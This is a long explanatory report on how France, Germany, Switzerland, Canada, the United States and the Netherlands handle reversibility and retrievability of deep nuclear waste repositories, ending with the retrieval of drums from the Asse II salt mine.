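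Staged construction means Andra digs and fills the repository in sections over about a century, so a government can stop the work between sections. ASNR has listed what Andra must deliver before each stage. For example, Andra must set a limit on gas pressure in the rock before it digs the first disposal cells.

Adaptable design concerns changes in energy policy. Andra has designed Cigéo for 83,000 cubic metres of waste, about half of which already exists. Andra must also show that it could adapt the repository to other waste, including the spent fuel that France would have to bury if it stopped reprocessing. Flexible operation covers smaller changes, such as late deliveries or closing the cells in a different order. ASNR wants Andra to specify the equipment and procedures this would require.

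Much of French reversibility is therefore unrelated to retrieving waste. A later government could use the same freedom to add more waste, although it would need a new authorisation to exceed the approved capacity.

The article's wording on retrieval is loose, requiring only that it be possible in ways, and for a period, consistent with the strategy for operating and closing the repository. Retrieval must remain possible for at least 100 years, but the article does not say how quickly Andra must be able to retrieve a package, at what cost, or how many. In 2000, the Finnish regulator interpreted Finland's rule as requiring retrieval "with reasonable resources", which was also vague but did at least refer to cost.

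### Retrieving packages from clay

Cigéo would take the waste left after reprocessing. The most radioactive part is glass in stainless steel containers. Andra would push these containers into cells, which are narrow, horizontal, steel-lined tubes more than 100 metres long. Less radioactive but long-lived waste would go into large galleries.

A robot could grip a package and pull it back out while the cell is open and in good condition, with no swollen clay around it as there is in KBS-3. However, the clay rock gradually squeezes the cells, so they have to hold their shape for over a century and leave enough clearance for the robot to work. The packages also have to stay intact. Their surfaces will rust, and in March 2026 Andra showed visiting members of OPECST how robots might clean them before removing them. Operators would presumably have to take out all the other packages in a cell to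 reach the innermost one.

The steel lining may be the weakest point. Andra plans to fill the gap between the lining and the rock with a cement-based material, but ASNR reported that the first mixture made the steel corrode at a significant rate. Work on other mixtures had made little progress, and large uncertainties remained about whether the steel parts were the right size. ASNR wants the safety case for retrieval to include the results of the corrosion research.

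Hydrogen could also make retrieval unsafe. Corroding steel releases it, as do some of the less radioactive packages when their radiation breaks down the material inside. Andra will ventilate the large galleries to prevent an explosive mixture, but ventilation stops when a gallery closes. ASNR says that before digging begins, Andra must show it can control the explosion risk, partly so that people can retrieve packages safely.

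Andra will test its retrieval methods during the pilot phase, which it wants to start with the decree and include all of construction. After trials without radioactive waste, the phase would end with about five years of real disposal. The high-level waste disposed of in those years would be three types that give off little heat. Amblard and Salmon expect the first high-level packages only from 2080, presumably meaning the hotter ones. The tests should therefore show whether the robots work in new cells, but they cannot show much about a lining that has been corroding for 80 years next to hot waste.

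### Who decides, and when retrieval ends

The main decisions would come at these points, if the project keeps to its present timetable.

| When | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| After the inquiry of 2026 | Authorisation to build, with earthworks from 2028 | Government, by decree |
| About 2050 | First radioactive packages, for the pilot phase only | Safety authority |
| About 2060 | Conditions of reversibility after the pilot phase | Parliament, by act |
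| After that act | Full operation | Safety authority |
| About 2150 | Final closure | Parliament, by act |

At least every five years, Andra must also review how it is putting reversibility into practice. It must update a master plan for operating the repository on the same cycle, in consultation with the public.

The vote around 2060 will decide whether Cigéo continues. ANCCLI (2025), the national association of local information committees, points out that no other French nuclear facility needs Parliament's approval to continue after the government has authorised it. Before the vote, Andra reports on the pilot phase, its reviewers comment and OPECST evaluates the results. Under the text the Assemblée nationale adopted in 2016, the safety authority cannot allow full operation of a repository that does not guarantee reversibility. Sweden's old plan for a first stage of 400 canisters would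 have led to a similar checkpoint.

The weakness of this vote is that by 2060 France would already have spent the 9.7 billion euros that initial construction is expected to cost, and some of the waste would be underground. Parliament could still refuse to go on, but it would be under much more pressure to continue than before construction. Amblard and Salmon suggest an extra evaluation by OPECST around 2040, which would at least let members examine the plans for reversibility before any waste arrives.

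Guaranteed retrievability ends when the repository closes. In 2017 IRSN, then the safety authority's technical adviser, wrote that it should last for the whole operating period, about a century, and no longer. Retrievability will decline before then, because Andra will close the repository in parts, and each seal makes the packages behind it harder to reach. How long a package stays easy to retrieve also depends on when it arrives. One that arrives in 2050 might be retrievable for a century, while one that arrives in 2145 might have only five years before Parliament considers closure.

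Cigéo relies on the clay for safety and containment after closure, so its steel packages and linings only need to keep the waste retrievable until then. A later society could still dig for the waste after closure, but would probably find it in worse condition than fuel in the copper canisters of a Nordic repository.

### A right of later generations to choose

Supporters of the French law present reversibility mainly as a right of later generations. When the Assemblée nationale debated the 2016 act, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, then president of OPECST, said that later generations would be able to stop, continue or modify the project for 100 years. People can value this choice without suspecting a fault in the repository. French experts who reviewed the alternatives in March 2026 found none realistic and advised against waiting for one. Amblard and Salmon see reversibility as a way to follow that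 advice while leaving the next generation some say in case the experts are wrong.

In 2023, Meuse Nature Environnement and other associations argued before the constitutional court that article L. 542-10-1 was unconstitutional because it guaranteed reversibility for only 100 years. They said people living after that could not reverse the choice, even if the repository was polluting their water.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) contains a principle that the court had never stated before. When Parliament adopts measures that could do serious and lasting harm to the environment, it must ensure that choices made for present needs do not compromise the ability of future generations and other peoples to meet their own needs, and it must preserve their freedom of choice in the matter.

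The court nevertheless upheld the article. It held that Parliament had provided enough guarantees, including the minimum period of reversibility, the pilot phase and the requirement for an act of Parliament to authorise closure. The Conseil d’État, the highest administrative court, then found that Cigéo met the legal requirement of reversibility.

The associations lost, but their argument raises a real problem. If later generations have a right to choose, it seems arbitrary to give that right to people alive in 2140 but not to those alive in 2240. This problem had already come up in the Swedish debate, because keeping the choice open for everyone means never closing the repository. The French court accepted a limited period for choosing but did not explain why it should last 100 years, and there is probably no principled reason for that length.

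### Objections from opponents and engineers

Opponents often say that the repository would be reversible in law but not in practice. Ronan Dantec, a senator who opposed the act, warned in the 2016 debate that it might define reversibility only vaguely. A group from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) develops this objection, arguing that without concrete measures to check compliance, Parliament may lack the information to judge whether the repository is reversible when it votes on closure. The group adds that courts would also lack objective criteria, which would make the requirement almost impossible to enforce.

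This is a good criticism of the article, which sets no standard for retrieval beyond its duration. It is weaker against the whole system, because the safety authority can attach technical conditions to the decree and has already said what evidence it wants. But the authority judges safety, and a retrieval method could be safe yet so slow or expensive that no government would use it.

One French promise of reversibility has failed. StocaMine, a store for highly toxic but non-radioactive waste, opened in 1999 in a potash mine in Alsace and was supposed to be reversible. A fire in 2002 ended deliveries. A parliamentary mission reported in 2018 that reliable records of the waste were missing, containers had deteriorated and the galleries were gradually closing in. It also found that some of those involved had encouraged the public to think the waste was there only temporarily.

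Amblard and Salmon call StocaMine an absolute counter-example and say that Cigéo repeats none of its mistakes. There is good reason to expect Cigéo to do better, because Andra is building new galleries for disposal in rock it has studied for over 20 years. StocaMine still shows that a legal duty of reversibility does not keep waste retrievable. Retrieval depends on records, sound packages and stable galleries, so the corrosion research at Cigéo probably matters more than the wording of the definition.

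Public consultation can also become nominal. The commission that oversees public debate counts three phases of consultation on Cigéo between 2018 and 2026 (CNDP, 2026). Members of the local committee at Bure told Amblard and Salmon that they were tired of constant consultations on files thousands of pages long, and the anti-nuclear members said so most sharply. Reviews every five years until 2150 would mean about 25 more rounds.

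Engineers and radiation specialists have the opposite worry, that France may take retrieval too seriously. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the national board that reviews Andra's research, told OPECST in December 2025 that any decision to retrieve waste must be justified, because handling the packages exposes workers to radiation. Andra says that retrieval should bring some advantage over leaving the waste in place. Amblard and Salmon say that some people will find this condition contrary to the spirit of the law.

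The disagreement is about whether later generations would need a reason to retrieve the waste. If they have a right to choose, they don't have to explain their choice. But workers would bear the risk of retrieval, and they are entitled to ask what it is for. The two positions are compatible as long as the people alive at the time judge the reasons. They would conflict if a regulator could veto retrieval on the grounds that the original decision had been sound.

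Delay also worries engineers. Experts generally regard the operating period as the most dangerous at Cigéo, because people will be moving radioactive packages through tunnels where a fire or explosion could occur. The 100-year minimum adds little to this danger, since Andra expects to need about a century to receive and place all the waste. But the danger would grow if Parliament kept postponing closure after 2150. At ASNR's request, Andra has agreed to study what would happen if people abandoned the repository while it was operating, and whether Andra could close it early to limit the damage.

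Retrievability could also weaken the barriers, though the evidence is less clear. Steel in the cells produces hydrogen after closure, and pressure builds if the gas cannot escape. ASNR notes that under very pessimistic assumptions the calculated pressure comes close to the level at which the clay would fracture on a large scale. Any design would include some of this steel, but a lining that has to last a century to allow retrieval probably needs more than one that only has to last until the packages are in. Under Swedish guidance, the applicant would be expected to show that the extra steel had a negligible effect compared with the same repository without it. ASNR instead asks Andra to set a maximum pressure with a margin below the fracturing threshold and to check it as construction proceeds.

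### Licensing and cost in 2026

Andra applied for authorisation in January 2023. In November 2025, ASNR found the safety case mature enough for this stage and saw nothing that ruled out a decree. It still wants more evidence on several subjects before waste arrives, including fire, explosions, the seals, and packages of waste mixed with bitumen, which can burn. The bitumen packages make up 18 per cent of the planned total. Building in stages allows the decision on them to wait for better evidence, because Andra will not place any during the pilot phase.

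The public inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026, earlier than the autumn date residents had expected. The national committee on nuclear transparency regretted that the government had brought it forward without consulting those concerned. People sent in 3,166 contributions, as nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026) reported. In August the inquiry commission gave a favourable opinion, with reservations about parliamentary oversight and reversibility. According to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026), the commission wants Parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reviews of reversibility. Opponents of the project have made similar complaints.

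The government still has to issue the decree, which Amblard and Salmon thought could come in 2027. They put the official cost at 37 billion euros, up from 25 billion in 2016. Yaktu gives 33.36 billion, possibly in prices from a different year. A director of Orano, the company that reprocesses the fuel, told Amblard and Salmon that the cost had risen by only 15 per cent after inflation. The total covers studies, construction and a century of operation, so it does not show how much pays for reversibility.

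### Why France and the Nordic countries differ

The most obvious difference is the rock. Finland and Sweden have no suitable clay, and they need copper canisters because water can move through cracks in their granite. Granite also makes retrieval easier, so the Finnish retrievability requirement changed almost nothing in the design. The French law, by contrast, requires Andra to keep steel-lined cells open while the surrounding clay squeezes them.

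Geology explains why a legal requirement matters more in France, but not why France wanted one. The 1991 act raised reversibility before France had chosen a type of rock, and the 1997 inquiries included a granite site. Finland also adopted a requirement and later dropped it, though its rock was the same. If geology were decisive, one would expect France, where retrieval is harder, to be the country without the rule.

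Reprocessing does not explain the French law either. France removes uranium and plutonium from its spent fuel before disposal, so the waste it plans to bury has little value as fuel. STUK thought demand for fuel was the most likely reason anyone would reopen a Finnish repository. If recovering fuel were the main motive for retrievability laws, Finland and Sweden should have the strictest ones, because they plan to bury whole fuel assemblies. Reprocessing may still have made it easier for France to promise reversibility, because the waste packages are smaller and easier to handle than whole assemblies in copper and contain far less plutonium that someone could steal.

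The history of protest fits the dates better. Protests led to the 1990 suspension and so to the 1991 act, and the 1997 inquiries turned reversibility into a public demand. Participants in a 2013 public debate found Andra's idea of retrievability vague. Andra then defined the term, and Parliament passed the 2016 act. French municipalities also cannot veto the project, whereas Eurajoki could have stopped the Finnish one. People who cannot refuse a repository at the start have more reason to want a promise that somebody can undo it later. But Finland had both the veto and, for nine years, a retrievability requirement, so one does not simply replace the other.

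The promise of reversibility has not ended the protests. Opponents gathered near Bure again in August 2026 for a festival under heavy security, and nuclear-news' *We will not capitulate* (2026) describes the festival as part of 30 years of opposition. Many of them object to burying the waste at all, and a right to dig it up again does not address that objection.

France adopted the requirement because of protest, and it has probably lasted because of parliament's role. The Finnish government could remove its requirement by decree, and the Swedish parliament left the matter to SKB. In France, members of parliament largely wrote the 1991 act themselves, and later acts gave Parliament further decisions to make. A French government would need a new act to drop reversibility, and since 2023 it would also have to persuade the constitutional court that later generations would still be free to choose.

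## Rules in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands

France guarantees retrievability only until its Cigéo repository closes. Germany requires that the waste also be retrievable for 500 years after closure, although it has not yet chosen a site. Switzerland, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands plan for retrieval too, but their rules differ in how long it must stay possible and how strictly they bind the builder. Neither Germany nor any of these four countries has started building a repository for spent fuel.

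### Germany

In 1977, the state government of Lower Saxony chose the salt dome at Gorleben for a national nuclear waste centre. Engineers expected the salt, which creeps slowly, to close tightly around the containers, and they did not plan to retrieve the waste. The design was coherent, because the creep that seals in the waste also makes it hard to retrieve. But protests against Gorleben went on for decades, and problems at the Asse mine, where operators must now remove waste they had meant to leave, made it harder to defend a repository designed without retrieval.

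The environment ministry introduced both present duties in its 2010 safety requirements. According to NEA's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2015), operators had to be able to retrieve containers until they sealed the shafts or ramps, and crews had to be able to handle the containers for 500 years after closure. These duties were for safety, because operation would last several decades, workers would build the most important seals during or at the end of that period, and people had to be able to correct technical or scientific errors.

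Germany's parliament restarted the search for a site in 2013 and asked a commission for advice. According to *Reversibilität in Entscheidungsprozessen*, the commission's tasks included criteria for correcting errors, covering retrieval, recovery and ways of finding the waste again. The commission presented retrievability and error correction as the new concept in a heading of its draft report, which the Deutscher Bundestag published.

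The German act now in force, the *Standortauswahlgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2017), makes final closure the aim. Section 1 requires the repository to allow retrieval throughout its operating phase and recovery for 500 years after the planned closure. The act defines retrievability as a planned technical means of removing containers and recovery as the unplanned removal of waste, so the builders must make recovery possible even though no one has to plan to carry it out.

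The 2013 version of the act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2013) defined recovery only as an emergency measure. The current act omits the emergency wording, so a government in 2300 could presumably also recover the fuel for its uranium. The change makes little difference to the builders, since a crew could lift the same container for either reason.

Germany's safety ordinance, the *Endlagersicherheitsanforderungsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2020), requires the operator to explain how it will keep the waste retrievable until decommissioning begins and what it will do to make recovery possible later. Before accepting any waste, the operator must also complete a trial run and have all the equipment for a possible retrieval working (gesetze.legal, *§ 16 EndlSiAnfV*). Finland asked much less of Posiva, which had to submit a plan and a cost estimate.

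The ordinance uses the same 500-year period in its rule against nuclear chain reactions. A chain reaction can sustain itself when the neutron multiplication factor reaches 1. The calculated factor must stay below 0.95 for 500 years after closure and below 0.98 after that. The stricter limit would give a crew recovering containers a wider safety margin, which may be the reason for it.

Other parts of the ordinance make retrieval harder. The operator has to close filled areas quickly and cut as few openings in the rock as possible, as Hartwig-Thurat, Kühn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bewertung von Rückholkonzepten*, a research report for the federal office that oversees nuclear waste disposal. A container could therefore lie behind backfill for decades and still count as retrievable, and a crew would have to dig through hot material to reach it. The report lists temperature, the strength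 of the rock and radiation from the containers as the main difficulties. Long-term safety has priority if it conflicts with retrievability, and measures for retrieval must not lower the level of safety.

The 500-year period is a compromise. Records might last that long, and engineers can design a steel container that stays strong enough to lift. But there is no sharp change at year 500, or at the end of France's 100 years. How much the duty affects the design depends on the rock and the container. A KBS-3 canister would probably meet it unchanged, whereas in salt or clay the designers may need a stronger container than safety alone requires.

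A revision of the act is under way, but retrieval does not seem to be part of it. The environment ministry, BMUKN (2025), presented plans in November 2025 to change ten areas, none of which concerned retrieval. It restated the aims of retrieval during operation and recovery for up to 500 years after closure in a background slide. The ministry wants to drop the target of choosing a site by 2031 and to make exploration mines optional. The federal disposal company, BGE, expects this to save 13 to 33 years (*Hintergrundinformationen zur Novellierung des Standortauswahlgesetzes*, 2026). It thinks surveys from the surface and boreholes could be enough to identify the best site. Engineers would probably learn less from these than from a mine about how tunnels behave over time, which matters for retrieval.

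Deutscher Bundestag's *Endlagersuche* (2026) reported in September that the environment minister, Carsten Schneider, had announced the revision for the autumn. According to ZDFheute's *Atommüll*, by late October the bill was due to go to the cabinet before the end of the year, and Schneider wanted a site by 2050. BGE had by then narrowed the search, which has excluded Gorleben since 2020, to less than 5 per cent of the country. The retrieval duties are therefore unlikely to bind an operator before the second half of the century, and parliament has plenty of time to change them.

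### Switzerland

The Swiss rule grew out of a local vote on a repository for less radioactive waste. The waste producers wanted to build it inside the Wellenberg, a mountain in the canton of Nidwalden, and needed the canton's permission to use the ground. In June 1995, about 52 per cent of voters refused it. Opponents had complained that the producers wanted permission to explore and build in a single step, and that nobody would be able to monitor the waste or retrieve it.

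In 1999 the Swiss federal government asked a group of experts, known as EKRA, to compare storage, disposal and designs in between. The group reported in 2000 that only geological disposal could protect people in the long term. It recommended a version it called monitored long-term geological disposal. Most of the waste goes into a main facility, where crews backfill the tunnels as they go. A small but representative amount goes into a separate pilot facility nearby, where people can monitor it with instruments for decades. If the pilot facility behaves as expected, a later government can close the whole repository with more confidence.

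Switzerland's Nuclear Energy Act (*Kernenergiegesetz*) of 2003 adopted this model. Under Article 37, an operator gets a licence only if it can retrieve the waste "without undue effort" until the repository closes. The act defines closure as the filling and sealing of all underground parts and the access tunnel. Closure follows an observation phase, which planners assume will last about 50 years. The last package to arrive would thus stay retrievable for several decades, whereas the last one at Cigéo might be retrievable for only five years.

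The NEA notes that a Swiss applicant must also submit a retrieval concept with its construction application, including an estimate of the radiation doses to workers and local people. It must test the methods for removing backfill and retrieving packages and show that they work reliably. The containers must stay strong enough to lift until the observation phase ends. If the barriers show signs of failing during operation and cannot be repaired, the operator must retrieve the packages. French law, by contrast, gives later generations the option of retrieval.

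The pilot facility partly solves the monitoring problem that SKB met at Äspö. Engineers can run cables to the waste in the pilot facility without weakening any barrier in the main one. Monitoring this waste would be a good way to discover a mistake that affects every package, such as a wrong assumption about how fast steel corrodes in this clay, but it would not reveal a bad weld on one package in the main facility. Fifty years is also a short time to observe a slow process, so a good result would mainly show that nothing had gone wrong early.

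After voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected the producers' project in 1995, the producers revised it to include monitoring and retrieval, and asked for permission to dig only an exploratory tunnel. In 2002 about 57 per cent of voters refused that too. Two votes in one canton, on slightly different questions, are limited evidence, but they count against the idea that people will accept a repository if the waste can be retrieved.

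The 2003 act also removed the cantons' power to veto a repository, though Swiss voters can still demand a national referendum on its general licence. The same act made retrieval a legal duty. This combination fits the French case, where municipalities have no veto either. Nagra, the Swiss waste organisation, applied in November 2024 for a general licence for a repository for all types of waste, in clay at Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich. It expects to place the first high-level waste there around 2060.

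### Canada

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state company, proposed sealing spent fuel 500 to 1,000 metres down in the granite of the Canadian Shield. A federal environmental panel chaired by Blair Seaborn held hearings on the concept and reported in 1998. The panel found that the company had, on balance, shown the concept to be safe enough for such an early stage from a technical point of view, but not from a social one. It also found that the concept lacked the public support it needed.

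The panel's members also disagreed about safety. Some trusted sealed rock, and others wanted early warning of a failure and access to the waste so that people could act on it. The main question is whether institutions or barriers are likely to fail first. If institutions fail first, keeping access open adds a danger and brings little benefit, because nobody will be there to use it. But if the safety analysis contains a mistake that shows up within a few decades, a sealed repository makes it much harder to respond. Neither side could prove its case, since the answer depends on how societies will behave over centuries.

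Canada's Parliament passed the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act in 2002. It required the companies that own the fuel to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which had to compare deep disposal with storage at the reactors and storage at one central site. In 2005 the NWMO recommended a combination of these called Adaptive Phased Management, and the government accepted it in 2007. The fuel is to go into a deep repository at a central site, with the option of storing it near the surface there first. People will monitor the fuel and be able to retrieve it until a later society decides to close the repository.

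This gave both groups on the panel part of what they wanted, since the fuel would end up in sealed rock, but only after a long period of monitoring and access. The retrievability duty comes from the plan the government accepted, not from the act, so a later government could accept a different plan without asking parliament to repeal a rule.

Canada's plan has no fixed date for closure, so Jensen and Westerlind's objection that nobody might ever close the repository applies to it. The French and Swiss laws at least require someone to consider closure. Canada probably accepted this weakness deliberately, because a fixed date would have settled in advance a decision the plan was meant to leave open.

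In November 2024, the NWMO chose a site in northwestern Ontario, after the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and the township of Ignace agreed to continue as potential hosts. The design resembles KBS-3, with copper-coated containers in bentonite clay and crystalline rock. Retrieval should therefore raise much the same problems as in Sweden, and an intact container should be about as recoverable, regardless of what the plan requires.

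### The United States

The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 requires any repository approved under it to be designed so that spent fuel can be retrieved "during an appropriate period of operation". The reasons it lists for retrieval are public health and safety, the environment, and recovering the fuel's valuable contents. The Act is unusual in naming the fuel's value so plainly. According to the NEA, retrieval would let the country reverse its decision to treat spent fuel as waste.

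Under the act, the energy secretary sets the length of the period, subject to approval by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's rules set a default of 50 years. Under the rules it issued in 1983, and again for Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 2001, operators must keep the waste retrievable while they place it and until the NRC has reviewed the results of a monitoring programme. The design meets this requirement if they could start retrieving any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after the first emplacement, unless the NRC sets a different period.

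The 50-year period is the time in which it must be possible to start a retrieval, and the work may take much longer. The NRC considers a schedule reasonable if retrieval takes about as long as building and filling the repository did. If that took 35 years, a retrieval that began in year 50 could end in year 85. The NRC may also allow backfilling or closure before the 50 years are over. The rule is therefore mainly a design requirement and does not guarantee 50 years of access.

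The 50-year period begins with the first package, though the NRC had first proposed counting from the end of emplacement. At a repository like Onkalo, which may take a century to fill, a period beginning with the first canister would end in the 2070s, with roughly half the fuel still to arrive. The separate duty to preserve the option of retrieval during emplacement would then matter more than the 50-year period.

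The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) imposes a weaker duty that extends beyond closure. Its standards require that people be able to remove most of the waste for a reasonable time after disposal. The EPA explained in 1985 that the intention was "not to make recovery of waste easy or cheap, but merely possible". Any mined repository can meet this requirement, so its main effect is to exclude methods such as injecting liquid waste into deep wells, much as a Swedish requirement might have excluded deep boreholes. It applies to WIPP, the repository for military waste in New Mexico, but not to repositories that the NRC licenses.

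Yucca Mountain suits a retrieval requirement better than most sites. The planned tunnels lie in volcanic rock above the water table, and the Department of Energy intended to leave them ventilated and without backfill for several decades, partly to remove heat. A machine on rails could have gone in and brought out a package. According to the NEA, an operator would need a licence amendment for any action that substantially affected retrievability before closure.

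Yucca Mountain never received any waste. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010 and Congress stopped funding the project, although the law still names Yucca Mountain as the site. The United States therefore reversed its decision when there was only an empty tunnel to abandon. Interest in spent fuel as a resource has since revived, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to assess reprocessing and recycling it as part of a new national policy. But if the government expects to use the fuel, it should keep it in storage.

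### The Netherlands

In 1993 the Dutch government rejected non-retrievable disposal for radioactive and other highly toxic waste. It required anyone who builds an underground facility to make every step reversible, so that people can retrieve the waste for whatever reason. The policy came from ideas about sustainable development, which held that waste should be prevented or else reused, and a sealed repository would rule out reuse. Retrievable disposal would let later generations apply a better method if they found one. If society broke down in the meantime, the waste would at least be deep underground.

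This last argument is only partly convincing, because an open repository, if abandoned, is safer than an open store on the surface but less safe than a closed repository. A government research programme reported in 2001 that retrievable disposal was technically feasible in both salt and clay. Keeping the waste retrievable would still require maintenance and supervision, and would make the repository more complicated and expensive.

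Dutch environmental groups generally opposed underground disposal because they opposed nuclear power and feared that solving the waste problem would help it continue. Many of them thought permanent government control was the least objectionable option. Making the waste retrievable could not address their objection to nuclear power, and it did not address that objection at Bure either.

The Netherlands has not yet had to build a repository that meets its retrievability policy, because it plans to keep the waste in buildings near Borssele for at least 100 years. The 2016 national programme required the waste to stay retrievable until the repository closed, and gave around 2130 as the expected date for the repository. Waiting lets the small Dutch programme collect more waste and lets its disposal fund earn interest for a century. It also relies on the state to look after the buildings and the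 fund for that long. SKB rejected monitored storage as a permanent solution because of this kind of reliance.

### The eight countries compared

The table compares these rules with the Nordic and French ones. "After closure" refers to a requirement that builders make retrieval possible after the repository is closed. The term is defined this way because people could dig for the waste in any of these countries, even without such a requirement.

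| Country | Legal basis | Period | Does the duty continue after closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Government decision of 1999, repealed in 2008; later only a plan and cost estimate for the construction licence | Under the old rule, as long as the barriers contained the waste | It did until 2008; no general duty now |
| Sweden | None; SKB's own design requirement | Until closure, under company policy | No |
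| France | Environmental Code, with further acts of Parliament to come | At least 100 years | No |
| Germany | Site selection act of 2017 and safety ordinance of 2020 | The operating phase, then 500 years for recovery | Yes, for recovery |
| Switzerland | Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 | Until closure, including the observation phase | No |
| Canada | Plan accepted by the government in 2007; no duty in the 2002 act | Until a later society decides to close | No |
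| United States | Act of 1982, NRC rules and EPA standards | By default, retrieval must be able to start up to 50 years after first emplacement | Only under the EPA standard, which exempts repositories licensed by the NRC |
| Netherlands | Government policy of 1993 and national programme of 2016 | Until closure | No |

Germany is the only one of the eight countries with a fixed period of recoverability after closure, which is 500 years. Finland's old rule would have lasted much longer. Germany's period is hard to compare directly with France's 100 years and the American 50 years, because those begin while operators are still filling the repository.

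### Motive, rock and politics

The NEA found that countries that wanted retrievability partly for safety set specific technical requirements for it, while others mostly required that it not impair safety. The Swiss and German rules fit this pattern, since both countries want working retrieval methods in case a crew has to deal with a failing barrier. Where the purpose is to leave later generations a choice, as in Canada and the Netherlands, the rules cover who may choose and contain little about equipment.

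The motives also justify requiring retrievability for different periods. Operational safety is a reason to require it while people are placing waste, and perhaps for some decades of observation. It gives little support for a duty lasting centuries, because the repository will no longer be operating. Justifying Germany's 500-year period requires the further argument that a later society might discover an error and still be able to act. The resource motive doesn't support any particular period well, since nobody knows when the fuel will be worth retrieving, if ever. Public consent probably depends less on the number of years than on who decides to close the repository.

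Countries also differ on what reasons justify retrieval. Japan's regulators told the NEA's conference in Reims that the only justification for reversing a decision was new evidence contradicting earlier knowledge about safety. The Dutch policy of 1993 allowed retrieval for any reason. A rule like Japan's would let later generations correct a mistake about safety, but not reverse the decision because they disagreed with it on other grounds.

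The type of rock explains some of the pattern. Sweden, Finland and Canada have chosen crystalline rock and copper containers, and none of them now has a general retrievability requirement in its legislation. France and Switzerland, which have chosen clay, both have one. This may be because copper containers and crystalline rock already make retrieval fairly practical, so a law would add little. Yucca Mountain does not fit this explanation, because retrieval would have been easy there and Congress still required it. Congress also passed its rule before choosing the site, and Germany adopted its retrieval rules while salt, clay and crystalline rock were all still possible.

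Politics explains the timing better. Retrievability became prominent in Switzerland after the Wellenberg vote, in Canada after the panel rejected the concept in its existing form, and in Germany after the long conflict over Gorleben. In each country, the national programme had stalled and the government needed a different proposal. Voters in the northern Swedish municipalities of Storuman and Malå also refused further siting work in the 1990s, but SKB continued in municipalities that were willing to have it, and parliament did not have to propose a new kind of repository.

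This pattern appears in only a handful of countries, and retrievability was one of several things that changed after each site was lost. Canada's siting process let communities withdraw, and Germany reopened its search to the whole country. Either change may have increased public trust more than the right to retrieve the waste did. Finland's government adopted a retrievability requirement without first losing a site, and dropped it a few years later with little effect on the project.

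## Asse II: retrieving waste from a mine that was not designed for it

The German disposal company BGE has to retrieve about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste from Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony. The people who put them there between 1967 and 1978 meant them to stay and made no plans for getting them out. BGE knows of no comparable project. Asse is therefore the best available test of how a country copes when a disposal site proves unsuitable and nobody has prepared a remedy.

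### What went into the mine

Asse II is one of three neighbouring mines that companies dug around 1900 for potash and rock salt. According to BGE's *Asse II mine*, the federal government bought it in 1965 for research into final disposal. The research soon included disposing of real waste, about 47,000 cubic metres in all.

The drums went into 13 old mining chambers, eleven of them 750 metres down and one each at 725 and 511 metres. Crews stacked the first drums but tipped later ones down slopes of loose salt, which was quicker and kept workers further from the radiation. Most of the drums hold low-level waste, but about 1,300 hold intermediate-level waste, which is more radioactive. Crews lowered these through a hole in the ceiling of the chamber at 511 metres, leaving a heap that BGE's progress report, *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026), describes as a cone about 20 metres across and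 5.6 metres high.

The planners thought the waste would be safe because salt that had survived for over 200 million years had to be dry, and because the salt would slowly creep and close around the drums. This argument was reasonable for untouched salt, but miners had spent half a century hollowing out Asse II, in places close to the edge of the salt, and the neighbouring Asse I had flooded in 1906. The drums were ordinary steel and could not be expected to last, so safety depended almost entirely on the mine staying dry.

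Asse II came under nuclear law only in 2009, and nobody had to write a safety case for it of the kind that SKB and Posiva have had to write. Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany probes Asse II waste* notes that the disposal was legal at the time but could not get a licence today.

### How the assumptions failed

In 1979, a local critic named Hans-Helge Jürgens warned that the mine could lose its stability and flood. The operator, a state research institute, rejected the warning. In 1988, ten years after the last drum arrived, workers found brine seeping in.

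The two problems that Jürgens described are connected. The salt between the chambers and the surrounding rock is thin on the southern side, and the rock presses on it. As the salt deforms, it cracks and lets in groundwater from the rock above. By then the water is too saturated with rock salt to dissolve more of it, but it can still dissolve the mine's potash salts and widen its path if it reaches them.

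The inflow has averaged about 12.8 cubic metres a day over the long term, which pumps can easily handle, but it might suddenly grow. In 2008 the public also learned that the institute operating the mine had been dealing with radioactively contaminated brine inside it. The federal government replaced the institute with its radiation protection office, BfS, which carried out a safety review in 2009. BfS concluded that it could not rule out an inflow too large to control, in which case nobody could close the mine in an orderly way.

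### Filling, moving or retrieving

The institute had planned to leave the waste in place, fill the mine and flood it with a magnesium chloride solution, which would not dissolve the potash salts as the incoming brine could. BfS reconsidered this plan and published a comparison of three options in January 2010.

The first was to fill the remaining cavities with concrete and leave the drums in place. This was the quickest option, and workers would not have to handle the waste. But BfS did not expect to be able to show that the waste would stay safely isolated in the long term.

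The second option was to move the drums to new chambers deeper in the same salt. Workers would have to open the old chambers and handle every drum, much as in a retrieval, and the result would still depend on the geology of the Asse. Nobody had shown that there was suitable salt deeper down. When BGE later drilled east of the mine, though not at those depths, it did not find the uniform rock salt it had expected and had to revise its plans fundamentally, which suggests that caution about the deeper salt was justified.

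BfS preferred the third option, retrieval, because it was the only one whose long-term safety did not depend on the Asse. It was also the most demanding. The NEA uses Asse to illustrate how many factors such a decision involves, including feasibility, cost, time, transport, new storage facilities and possibly a new repository. It adds that the weight people give each factor depends on attitudes at the time of the decision, which nobody can predict when the waste goes in. BfS gave most weight to long-term safety. Someone who cared more about the workers, or about finishing before the mine flooded, could have used the same comparison to argue for filling the mine.

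Parliament made retrieval the legal aim in 2013. Under Section 57b of the Atomic Energy Act, BGE must close the mine without delay and should remove the waste first. It must stop the retrieval if the safety risks to workers or the public become unacceptable, for example because it cannot keep to the dose limits or control the brine. BGE would make that decision itself, and the federal regulator would review it.

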